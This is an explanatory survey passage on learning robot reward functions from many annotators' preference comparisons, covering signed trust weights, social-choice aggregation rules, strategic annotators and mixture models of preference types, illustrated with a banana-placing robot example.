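A negative weight reverses an answer's effect on the reward model. If an annotator with a weight of −1 chooses B, the effect is the same as if an annotator with a weight of 1 had chosen A.

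#### The reward and its negative

This argument depends on the reward model already ranking segments in the correct order. But the formula depends only on the product of the trust weight and the reward difference, so reversing the sign of the whole reward function and of every trust weight leaves all the predicted answers unchanged. The reversed model fits the data equally well, but a robot trained on its reward would learn to minimize the correct reward.

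Hosseini and colleagues resolve disagreements in favor of the majority. Training starts with equal trust in every annotator and a reward of zero for everything, so the first update is close to an ordinary fit to the pooled data, and its direction depends on which side has more annotators. Later updates reinforce that direction.

They tested this without a robot, on made-up trajectories with a known reward. Reliable annotators tended to choose the better segment, reversed annotators the worse one, and random annotators guessed. The table shows how often the program learned the reward the right way round in 200 runs, compared with a version that started from large random rewards.

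| Four annotators | Start from zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Starting from zero is clearly better if most annotators are reliable, but it fails badly if most are reversed. The researchers found the same threshold across all possible mixtures of ten annotators. The program learned the right reward in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal, and learned the reversed reward when the reliable ones were outnumbered. Random annotators made little difference except near the threshold.

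Hosseini and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, the answers determine the reward and the trust weights up to this choice of sign and a harmless constant. The proof requires annotators to label some of the same pairs. It does not cover the robot experiments, where each annotator labelled different pairs, as crowd workers often do.

#### Results on robot tasks

On three of the four simulated control tasks, the labels came from four scripted annotators, one of whom gave reversed labels. In the sweeping task, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. RIME's success rate was roughly half of TriTrust-PBRL's, and PEBBLE's stayed near zero. On the cheetah task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, while RIME, the best of the other preference-based methods, scored at most 570. TriTrust-PBRL also kept a high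 success rate at opening a door, while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

Part of this advantage comes from the choice of test. Hosseini and colleagues point out that RIME was not designed for annotators who are consistently wrong. When a random annotator replaced the reversed one, the gaps between methods shrank, although TriTrust-PBRL still matched the true-reward result on the cheetah task.

On the fourth task, the walker, the researchers varied the mix of five annotators and the number of answers. With two reliable annotators, two random ones and 500 comparisons, the robot scored 533 when the fifth annotator was reversed and 263 when the fifth was also random. With few answers, a reversed annotator was more useful than a random one in three of the four matched tests, but the gap had closed by 3,000 answers.

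A test on the same task compared signed weights with a reliability model like Crowd-BT's, which can also represent people who are always wrong. Learning was faster with signed weights, and the score reached about 950, against about 850 with the reliability model. Reaching that score required an extra adjustment that reduces the influence of annotators with weights near zero. Everyone starts with full trust, so random annotators initially influence the reward as much as reliable ones. Without the adjustment, the score levelled off at about 550.

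### A minority with a different goal

The main objection to this approach is that a person who consistently wants something else looks just like a person who is consistently wrong. Suppose four people label the banana clips, three with Ana's tastes and one with Ben's, and the reward model has learned Ana's reward. Ben disagrees with it about two of the three possible pairs, because he prefers the toy shelf to both the meal shelf and the counter. If he judges all three pairs equally often, the trust weight that best fits his answers is about −0.2, compared with 1 for Ana.

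The program now treats Ben's votes for the toy shelf as mild evidence for the meal shelf. It also inverts his answers when he agrees with the others. If he chooses the meal shelf over the counter, as Ana would, the program counts that in favour of the counter. A majority vote would only have outvoted Ben, but inverting his answers can leave him with a robot that suits him less than if he had never answered.

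An annotator has to disagree with the majority fairly thoroughly before the method inverts their answers. In Hosseini and colleagues' synthetic tests, an annotator who reversed a random quarter of their answers ended with a slightly positive weight, and one who reversed half ended near zero. Someone who shares most of the majority's preferences and differs only on whether the mug needs a coaster would probably keep a positive weight but be outvoted on coasters.

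The spectral meta-learner has a similar problem, since it too can give a person a negative weight. Parisi and colleagues found that it resists a "cartel", a small group that tries to steer the result towards its own target. In their simulations, the combined labels were still almost perfect when a cartel made up 20% of the crowd. This is useful against sabotage, but Chhan and colleagues use the same word for any minority whose goals differ from the majority's, and resisting such a minority means giving its answers little effect.

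The researchers reply that they never meant their methods for such cases. Hosseini and colleagues assume a single intended reward and a reliable majority, and warn that reversing a dissenter's preferences "could override valid preferences" where people legitimately want different things. Chhan and colleagues assume that more than half the crowd shares an understanding of what the robot should do. They allow for minorities who don't share it, and tried using the weights to detect them.

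This is a fair defence of the methods, but users still have to decide whether the assumption holds. If a program assigns someone a weight of −0.2, that number alone can't be used to determine whether they misread the question or prefer the other shelf.

Real crowd data do not settle the question either. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes crowd workers who give conflicting labels to the same pair of robot trajectories, and criticises the usual practice of fitting one reward model to such labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that none of the methods tested predicted a set of crowd-sourced labels well, and that choosing questions carefully was no better than choosing them at random. The researchers suspect that the crowd held several distinct preferences. They may be right, but a crowd that wanted one thing would also be hard to predict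 if it made as many mistakes as Cheng and colleagues' students.

A designer can make the assumption more plausible by giving annotators written instructions, as Christiano and colleagues did, but whoever writes the instructions has already chosen between Ana's preferences and Ben's.

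## Second view: a single reward should be a chosen compromise

Ana and Ben share a kitchen, and the banana can be on only one shelf. Even a robot that knew exactly what each of them wanted might have to put it where one of them didn't want it. People who take the second view accept that a shared robot has to compromise, and argue that someone should choose the compromise openly. Pooling everyone's comparisons already produces a compromise, but the designers may not know which one.

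The research comes mainly from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Most of it is mathematics or experiments on language models, which developers train with a similar loop called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The experiment closest to robotics simulates a delivery vehicle on a small grid.

### What pooled comparisons compute

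Suppose a share p of the answers favour outcome A over outcome B, and the reward model predicts A with probability s. The average loss per answer is

loss = −p · log s − (1 − p) · log(1 − s)

The slope of this loss is zero when s equals p. With enough data, the model therefore learns the share of answers that favour A, and the fitted reward gap is log(p / (1 − p)).

If the answers come from several groups, p is the average of the groups' own probabilities, weighted by how many answers each group gives. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives this result for any number of groups. If Ana and Ben each give half the answers about the two shelves, 63% will favour the top shelf, midway between Ana's 98% and Ben's 27%. The fitted reward gap is then 0.51, but the average of Ana's gap of 4 and Ben's gap of −1 is 1.5, so averaging people's answers is different from averaging their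 rewards.

With three or more outcomes, one number per outcome usually can't reproduce every share. If every pair appears equally often, the loss is smallest when, for each outcome x,

Σ predicted chance that x beats y = Σ share of people who prefer x to y

where both sums run over all the other outcomes y. Raising an outcome's reward raises its predicted wins, so the outcomes with more actual wins must end up with higher rewards. Scoring options by how often they beat the others is a voting rule called the Borda count.

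Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled Bradley–Terry learning ranks outcomes by their Borda counts even when the answers come from people with different preferences. The proof assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any outcome any score. It also adds a small penalty on large rewards so that a best fit always exists. In a synthetic test, the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count and differed from each outcome's average value.

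Robot datasets rarely meet these conditions. They may contain only a few hundred answers, and many programs choose informative pairs instead of random ones. The Borda count is therefore only a rough guide to what a pooled robot reward will favour.

### How half-finished attempts can change the target

Suppose 55% of people rank the top shelf first, then the bottom shelf, then the counter. The other 45% rank the bottom shelf first, then the counter, then the top shelf. Everyone answers without mistakes, and every pair appears equally often. For each outcome, the table shows the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, and its average number of wins against the other two.

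| Outcome | Against top | Against bottom | Against counter | Average wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom shelf | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Top shelf | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Counter | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

The robot learns to use the bottom shelf, although a majority prefers the top shelf to both the bottom shelf and the counter. If the top shelf's reward is set to 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.53 for the bottom shelf and −0.99 for the counter. With these rewards, the model predicts that 37% of people prefer the top shelf to the bottom one, but 55% actually do. The model makes this error because everyone prefers the bottom shelf to the counter, which raises the bottom shelf's fitted reward.

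If people had compared only the two shelves, the top shelf would have won. Adding a partial completion to the comparisons changed the target, even though nobody's preferences changed. If a program draws recordings at random and the two shelves appear equally often, the bottom shelf wins once the counter makes up more than a tenth of the recordings. A robot that is still learning will leave many jobs half done, so the shelf it ends up preferring may depend on how skilled it was when people judged it.

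Everyone ranks the bottom shelf first or second, while 45% of people rank the top shelf last. A household could reasonably prefer either the majority's favourite or the option that nobody ranks last. It is also hard to keep the choice between two options from depending on how people rank the other options. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) draws this lesson from a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, which shows that a voting rule based on rankings must allow some of this dependence to avoid giving control to a dictator or a small group.

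However, the choice should not depend on how many nearly identical recordings of the counter are in the dataset. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes work from 2025 that reweights the Bradley–Terry loss so that near-copies of an option don't affect the result. A designer could also remove unfinished attempts before comparing shelves, but then the robot would not learn whether an unfinished job is better than none.

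### A minority that cares more

Now suppose 60% of people value the top shelf at 2 and the bottom shelf at 0, while the other 40% value the top at 0 and the bottom at 5. People in the majority choose the top shelf 88% of the time, and people in the minority choose it 0.7% of the time. The top shelf gets about 53% of the pooled choices, so it receives the higher reward, even though its average value is 1.2 and the bottom shelf's is 2.0.

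Once people almost always give the same answer, caring more can hardly change how often they give it. If the minority valued the bottom shelf at 50 instead of 5, the shelf's average value would be 20, but the pooled share for the top shelf would still round to 0.53.

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this with a formula. When each person answers consistently, an outcome's Borda count is its average percentile rank across people's individual lists. A person's favourite tops their list whether they like it slightly or vastly more than the alternatives. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students. Most find information about grants for low-income students a minor nuisance, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the few who need it.

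This can also be an advantage, because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, it could be "quite dangerous" to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. For example, a robot that maximised average value could end up serving whoever had the strongest preferences about fruit.

Pooled learning ranks outcomes by their average value if people's values vary around the average in the same way for every outcome. Alternative targets are unlikely to meet this condition, since people may disagree sharply about the two shelves and hardly at all about the counter. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. They propose recording how widely the values vary, an approach that belongs to the fourth view.

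#### How far pooling can fall short

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. In the shelf example, the ratio is 2.0 / 1.2, or about 1.7.

The worst case depends on β, the largest gap that any person can have between two outcomes on the Bradley–Terry scale. If each person answers one question, every method has a distortion of at least

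(β / 2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many outcomes. With a β of 5, as in the shelf example, this is about 2.5. The proof uses a small minority that cares a lot about one outcome and a majority that mildly prefers all the others. Gölz and colleagues choose the sizes of the groups so that people split evenly on every pair. The answers then look like coin tosses, and no method can tell which outcome the minority wants.

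Pooled learning's distortion is at most the square of this number, or about 6.4 in the example. For large β, the distortion is at least about β, which is twice the best possible. Developers of language models usually limit how far training may move a model from its starting point. Under such a limit, pooled learning's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing pairs it has no upper bound. Robots that learn from scratch are not trained under this limit, but the result could matter for designers who fine-tune an existing robot policy.

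An alternative called Nash learning has the best possible guarantee with or without the limit. It looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture, that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. When 55% of people prefer the top shelf to each alternative, it chooses the top shelf, however many recordings show the counter. But it also chooses the top shelf in the example with the intense minority, because 53% of the answers favour it. The guarantee limits how bad the result can be but doesn't ensure the best average. These results are purely theoretical, and the worst cases may be rare in practice.

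### Choosing a welfare rule

A designer who has an estimate of each person's reward can choose the compromise directly with a welfare rule, which scores an outcome based on the satisfaction of everyone affected. Average welfare is the mean of everyone's rewards. Worst-off welfare is the lowest reward anyone gets. The geometric mean multiplies the rewards together and takes a root, so an outcome scores poorly if anyone's reward is close to zero.

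These rules can choose different outcomes. The table uses the values from the previous example and adds the counter, which everyone values at 1.

| Rule | Top shelf | Bottom shelf | Counter | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons (average wins) | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.90 | Top |
| Average | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Bottom |
| Worst-off | 0 | 0 | 1 | Counter |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 1 | Counter |

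Protecting the worst-off person makes the robot leave the job half done, which is nobody's first choice. This may be right if putting the bananas on the wrong shelf would really upset someone, but a household might not think a robot that leaves them on the counter is worth buying.

Designers can also choose something in between. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a family of rules with one setting, α:

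welfare = (1/α) · log(average of exp(α · reward))

As α approaches 0, this becomes the average. As α becomes very negative, it approaches the worst-off person's reward. In the example, an α of −0.5 is already enough to select the counter.

#### Comparing one person's satisfaction with another's

All these rules require comparing the size of different people's values. If the minority's values were half as large, the bottom shelf's average would fall to 1.0 and the top shelf would win. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't provide a common scale for these comparisons, because it measures how consistently each person chooses. A person with a gap of 5 chooses the better option 99.3% of the time, but a careful person with a mild preference can give the same answers as a careless person with a strong one. Large gaps are also hard to measure, because a gap of 5 produces one contrary answer in about 150,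 and a gap of 10 one in about 22,000.

The geometric mean avoids the problem of scale. Doubling one person's rewards multiplies every outcome's score by the same factor, so the robot's choice stays the same. But the result depends on where zero is on each person's scale, which comparisons can't determine. Adding 1 to every value in the example changes the scores to 1.93 for the top shelf, 2.05 for the bottom shelf and 2.00 for the counter, so the robot would now choose the bottom shelf.

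Park and colleagues mention John Nash's bargaining rule, which measures each person's rewards from their own worst outcome. This sets a zero point for each person, but the choice again depends on which outcomes are listed. If the list also included dropping the banana on the floor, which everyone valued at −1, the choice would move from the counter to the bottom shelf.

Park and colleagues also show how to get average welfare if each person gives a probability instead of a single choice. The designer combines the probabilities with a geometric mean instead of the ordinary average. In the two-shelf example, combining 88% and 0.7% this way gives 31% for the top shelf instead of 53%. The 31% is exactly what the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the average rewards of 1.2 and 2.0. But the method requires people to report their probabilities accurately, and few can distinguish a 99% preference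 from a 99.9% one.

Asking which outcomes people would accept avoids some of these difficulties. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge chatbot answers to 107 prompts, with three people judging three answers to each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. But people accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, the figure would have been about 80%. The study therefore shows that people often accept several options, but not that they accept the same ones.

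### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF is the best-known method based on the welfare of the worst-off. Chakraborty and colleagues apply the rule to groups instead of individuals. They first use expectation–maximisation (EM) to sort the annotators into a fixed number of groups and learn a reward for each. They then train one policy by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusting the policy in that group's favour.

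In a small experiment with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single pooled reward produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, another language model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. One group wanted answers a child could understand, and the other wanted answers only a specialist could follow. When the groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted the first group's preferences with 67% accuracy and the second's with 70%. When the first group was ten times larger, the accuracies were 72% and 42%, so the model did worse than guessing for the minority. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

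| Training | Group wanting simple answers | Group wanting specialist answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, equal groups | 56% | 52% |
| Pooled reward, 10 to 1 | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60% |

The test used only 50 prompts, so a difference of two percentage points is about one prompt. The minority's improvement from 45% to 60% is more substantial, but the people were simulated.

The only robot-like test involved a vehicle delivering goods to two groups on a grid. Chakraborty and colleagues show that their method found a route serving both groups, but they give no numerical results.

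In the film-review and delivery tests, one policy could satisfy both groups, because a review can be both positive and short, and a vehicle can stop twice. A harder test would give the groups incompatible targets, such as different shelves for the same banana. Comparisons don't determine each group's zero point, so a program needs a further convention to identify the worst-off group. For example, it could score every group relative to the same starting policy.

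In what they call an impossibility result, Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a policy trained on one pooled reward must serve a minority group worse than a policy trained for that group alone. The gap grows as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. When people want incompatible things, any shared policy would leave such a gap, including the one that MaxMin-RLHF produces. The theorem is therefore a better argument for serving people separately than for choosing one compromise over another.

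### When a linear reward overrules everyone

If everyone prefers one outcome to another, a compromise reward should at least rank the preferred outcome higher. The Borda count guarantees this, so pooled learning does too when the reward model can give any score to any outcome. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that the guarantee fails for linear rewards.

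Their proof uses three options and a near-copy of each. To adapt it to a robot that carries things past people, suppose clips A, B and C differ in the robot's speed and its distance from the people.

| Clip | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| C′, a near-copy of C | −0.01 | 0.005 |

A zero means an ordinary level, so C′ is slightly slower than C and keeps slightly more distance. A and B also have near-copies that are slower by 0.01. 60% of the judges give speed a weight of 1 and distance a weight of 3. The other 40% dislike speed, with a weight of −1, and don't care about distance. Everyone prefers C′ to C, the majority because it keeps more distance and the minority because it is slower.

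The pooled reward ranks C above C′. Nearly all the comparisons are between clips that differ a lot, and these determine the weights. The majority ranks A first, B second and C last, and the minority reverses the order. The best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, which speed alone can do. The fitted weights are about 0.27 for speed and almost 0 for distance, so C′, the slower clip, scores lower. A more flexible reward model could have scored C′ slightly higher without changing anything else.

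Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with a broad class of loss functions, including the standard one. They also show that pooling can fail to produce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when some set of weights would produce one. A neural network is less restricted, but the problem can return if a designer freezes most of the network and trains only the last layer, which is a weighted sum.

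They propose a different rule, based on Copeland's rule from voting theory. Each option scores a point for every other option that it beats by a majority. The program then builds a ranking from the top down. For each place, it picks the highest-scoring option that some set of feature weights could put there, while respecting every unanimous preference. In the earlier example with the 55% majority, Copeland's rule would choose the top shelf.

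The rule requires knowing which option the majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous. This is hard to determine from a robot dataset with one answer per pair. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information from a sample of people, or fitting a reward to each person first. They did no experiments and say they were not trying to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the trade-offs of imposing these requirements on a reward model.

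### When people answer strategically

Once people know how their answers affect the robot, they may have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with the 55% majority, truthful answers lead the robot to use the bottom shelf. Suppose everyone in the majority pretends to like the bottom shelf less than the counter. The average wins become 1.10 for the top shelf, 1.00 for the counter and 0.90 for the bottom shelf, so the robot uses the top shelf, the majority's first choice. But if the top shelf is full, the robot will leave the banana on the counter, although everyone in the household would rather have it on the bottom shelf.

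People can also get their way by exaggerating their preferences. If Ana and Ben compare only the two shelves and answer truthfully, Ben chooses the bottom shelf 73% of the time, and 63% of their combined answers favour the top. If Ben chooses the bottom shelf every time, the share for the top falls to 49% and he wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that pooled learning can be manipulated this way, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists strategic annotators as one of the field's unsolved problems.

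Worst-off rules are also vulnerable to people exaggerating their preferences. In an example from Park and colleagues, one person prefers the first of two answers with a probability of 0.6, and everyone else prefers it with a probability of 0.2. A rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gives to each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1, gives the first answer one third. If the first person instead claims a probability of 13/15, the result becomes 0.6, which is their true preference, no matter how many other people there are.

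Park and colleagues discourage lying by charging people for their influence. The program chooses the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's reported probabilities. Each person then pays according to how far their answer moved the result away from what would have suited the others best. Nobody can gain by lying, provided that people weigh the charge against the result as the researchers assume. The experiments covered only text summarisation and did not test the payments with people. A company might be able to adjust what it pays its annotators, but Ana and Ben probably wouldn't pay a fee whenever they tell the robot where the fruit goes.

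In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study methods that don't use payments. They show that annotators can gain by lying under both MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises a welfare function, and that one strategic annotator can make the second method's result almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, with k annotators, any method that never rewards lying can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare. A classic voting theorem implies that such a method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options.

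One compromise is to estimate each person's feature weights separately and take the median of each weight. Suppose three people's speed weights are 1, 2 and 3. If the third person claims 30 instead, the average jumps from 2 to 11 but the median stays at 2. The method also evaluates policies cautiously where there is little data. With enough data, people can gain little by lying, but the proof assumes that the robot can vary each feature independently of the others. A robot arm often can't, because moving faster may mean spilling more, and the only route to the top shelf may pass close to someone's head.

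## Third view: preference types can be separated even in anonymous answers

A compromise between Ana and Ben should start from what each of them wants, and pooling the answers loses that information. People who take the third view would rather learn a separate reward for each type of preference.

Myers and colleagues give two reasons why sorting the answers by person may not be enough. First, it leaves only one person's answers for training each reward, and robot data are expensive. Second, a person may have different goals at different times. For example, a usually timid driver may drive more aggressively when in a hurry. Labelling every answer by hand is no easier, because the line between timid and aggressive driving is unclear.

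A mixture model assumes that each answer comes from one of a few preference types, each with its own reward function. It jointly estimates the reward functions and each type's share of the answers, without needing names or type labels. This works only if the answers contain enough information to separate the types, and anonymous comparisons sometimes don't.

### Demonstrations with several intentions

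Some earlier methods inferred several goals from demonstrations instead of comparisons. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a method from Babes and colleagues (2011), who used expectation–maximisation (EM) to group demonstrations by the reward that best explains them. A later study used EM in the same way to group students by their learning behaviour, with each situation described by 17 discrete features. Most methods of this kind also require discrete features, which is a serious restriction for a robot arm because its joints can be at any angle.

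Later methods relaxed other assumptions. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses neural networks and doesn't fix the number of goals in advance. Each demonstration can start a new group or join an existing one, and it is more likely to join a larger group. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models a single demonstrator who switches between goals over time, like the driver who is sometimes in a hurry.

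### How comparisons can hide the types

Suppose half of a large group values the top shelf at 2, the counter at 0 and the bottom shelf at −2, and the other half has the opposite values. Someone in the first half chooses the top shelf over the bottom one 98% of the time, and someone in the second half does so 2% of the time. Together, the two halves choose each shelf equally often. The same happens with every other pair, because under the Bradley–Terry model the probabilities for a reward gap and its negative add up to 1. People with no preference would also answer every pair 50–50.

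*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses such opposite rewards to prove that comparisons can't always determine people's preferences when each person gives one answer, no matter how many people answer. A pooled reward model would give all three placements the same score, even though everyone has a strong preference.

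It can also be unclear from comparisons what people disagree about. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that applies easily to the banana. Suppose half the people value both shelves at 2 and the counter at 0, and the other half value both shelves at −2 and the counter at 0. They disagree about whether the banana should go on a shelf at all, not about which shelf. Their combined answers split 50–50 on every pair, so we can't tell from comparisons whether they disagree over alternative targets or over partial completion.

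Uneven answers are ambiguous too. If 70% of answers favour one clip, 70% of people may firmly prefer it and 30% the other. Everyone may instead lean slightly towards it and choose it 70% of the time. Or 40% may firmly prefer it while the other 60% have no preference and pick at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices about a pair can't distinguish these cases. A designer has to collect other data to tell them apart, such as repeated answers from the same person and answers from people who were allowed not to choose.

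#### How rare the failures are

Zhang and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons determine a mixture of two types in nearly every case, given at least five clips and unlimited answers. The exceptions have zero probability of occurring if the rewards and the types' shares are chosen at random. One exception is two equal groups with exactly opposite rewards.

The number of clips matters because each pair of clips provides one equation, based on its share of answers, and there must be at least as many equations as unknowns. Only differences in reward affect the answers, so with five clips each of the two types has four unknown reward differences. Adding the first type's share gives nine unknowns, and five clips form ten pairs. With four clips there are seven unknowns but only six pairs. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so the researchers used computer algebra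 to check one numerical example and a theorem from algebraic geometry to extend the result to nearly all others.

This is consistent with the result from Saravanan and colleagues, who consider each pair separately and assume nothing about how its answers relate to those for other pairs. Zhang and colleagues assume that there are exactly two types and that each follows the Bradley–Terry model. If real people's mistakes don't follow that model, a program could wrongly attribute the mismatch to a second type.

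The result also doesn't cover how much data is needed. If the two opposite groups were split 51 to 49, the top shelf would win about 51% of its comparisons with the bottom shelf. Distinguishing this from 50% with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 answers, and a single reward that slightly favoured the top shelf would explain the answers almost as well. Robot datasets with a few hundred comparisons may therefore be too small in many cases that the theorem covers.

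### What a ranking adds

Rankings can separate groups that comparisons can't. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) compare the successive choices in the Plackett–Luce model to drawing balls from a bag. Each ball's chance of being drawn next is its value divided by the total value of the balls still in the bag.

With rewards of 2, 0 and −2, a person in the first half ranks the top shelf first with probability 0.87 and then ranks the counter above the bottom shelf with probability 0.88, so the full order has probability 0.76. Someone with the opposite rewards gives this order with probability 0.002. Across both halves, each of the two extreme orders has a probability of about 0.38, compared with 0.17 if nobody had a preference.

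The table compares the three populations that answer every pair 50–50.

| Population | Counter ranked first | Counter ranked second |
|---|---|---|
| Half want the top shelf, half the bottom | 12% | 77% |
| Half want either shelf, half the counter | 43% | 15% |
| No preference | 33% | 33% |

The additional information comes from knowing that the same person made several choices. Someone who ranks the counter between the shelves has answered three comparisons at once. If a program split that ranking into three anonymous comparisons and mixed them with everyone else's, the information about types would disappear.

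#### Choosing a favourite from three

The first column of the table shows that, with enough answers, we could distinguish the populations in this example by asking people only for their favourite placement, rather than a ranking of all three. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier result from economics to show that one choice from three options per person is enough to determine how preferences vary across a population. Their result assumes linear rewards, an unlimited number of people, and options that differ enough from one another.

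Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They assume that the values people give to options follow a joint bell curve, and try to learn its correlations, such as whether people who like the top shelf also tend to like the counter. They prove that infinitely many sets of correlations fit any given pairwise choice probabilities, but only one fits the probabilities of choosing each option from every group of three.

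They also prove how many answers are enough. The number grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and no method that asks about three options at a time could improve much on that growth rate. But the formula also divides by the 24th power of the probability of the rarest order of any three options. If that probability is 0.1, this multiplies the number of answers by 10²⁴, so the formula doesn't help in deciding how many people to recruit.

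### How many clips to rank

A ranking also needs enough clips. Zhao and colleagues prove that rankings of three options can't always separate two types, because two different mixtures of types can produce each order equally often. Rankings of four options can always separate two types, though which type is called the first is arbitrary. More generally, separating M types in every case requires rankings of at least 2M options.

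If rare exceptions are acceptable, fewer options are enough. Zhao and colleagues show that rankings of K options determine nearly every mixture of M types if K is at least 6 and

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2) / 2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. This covers two types with six options, six types with eight, and 24 types with ten. Myers and colleagues extend the result to datasets with more clips than a single ranking includes, which is usually the case for robot datasets.

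Myers and colleagues therefore had people rank six clips at a time to learn two types. Six clips are enough, but the result for four options suggests that fewer would also work. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that, with at least four options, two types can also be learned from some questions that don't ask for a full ranking. For example, people can name their favourites from sets of two, three and four options.

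These limits matter because a program will fit as many types as its designer requests, whether or not the data determine them. Zhao and colleagues discuss a 2008 study that fitted four types to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted them as voting blocs. Neither theorem guarantees that such a result is unique, so a different set of blocs might have fitted the votes equally well. A program that reported four kinds of fruit preference from rankings of five clips could mislead a household in the same way.

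### Learning two rewards from rankings

Myers and colleagues applied these ideas to robots. In their model, each type m has a linear reward Rₘ and provides a share αₘ of the answers. With the K trajectories numbered from best to worst, the probability of a ranking is

P(ranking) = Σₘ αₘ · Πᵢ exp Rₘ(i) / (exp Rₘ(i) + … + exp Rₘ(K))

For each type, the model multiplies the probabilities of the successive choices in a ranking. It then averages the results over the types, weighted by their shares. The type can change between rankings but not within one, so the same person can answer one ranking as a timid driver and the next as a hurried one.

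The program estimates every type's weights and share. It begins with a prior, which describes how plausible each combination is before anyone answers. In this prior, weights near zero are more likely than large ones, and all divisions of the shares are equally likely. The program multiplies the prior by the probability of every ranking people have given. The result, called the posterior, is high for combinations that fit the answers without extreme weights.

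There are too many combinations to check them all, so the program samples them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It starts from one combination and proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if it raises the posterior, and sometimes if it lowers it. Over many steps, the program visits combinations in proportion to their plausibility.

The program runs 100 of these searches for 200 steps each and keeps only the last combination from each. A single long search can get stuck on one of the posterior's several separate peaks. For example, swapping the names of the two types gives a second peak exactly as high as the first.

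#### Choosing which clips to show

A set of 1,000 clips contains more than a quadrillion possible groups of six, and many would teach the robot little. Myers and colleagues choose the group with the highest information gain, which measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights and shares:

gain(question) = average of log ( P(answer | one combination) / average P(answer) )

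The outer average runs over the sampled combinations and the answers each one predicts. The average inside the brackets runs over all the sampled combinations. The gain is high when different combinations confidently predict different answers. It is low when they all predict the same answer, or when they all predict that a person will be unsure.

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that people are split between the two shelves or that they have no preference. A question about any two placements has zero information gain because people would answer 50–50 in either case, so no number of pairwise questions would help. Asking someone to rank all three placements has a gain of about 0.14 bits, which is small, so the robot would need many rankings to be confident.

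To find a good group, the program starts with six clips and repeatedly tries replacing one, which is much faster than checking every group. Choosing the best next question each time does not guarantee the best series, and Myers and colleagues note that the resulting series can be much worse in contrived cases.

### Simulated tests

Myers and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 trajectories from LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing game, and on 351 recordings of a real Fetch robot placing the banana. The Fetch recordings varied in shelf, speed, grip and the banana's final position on the shelf.

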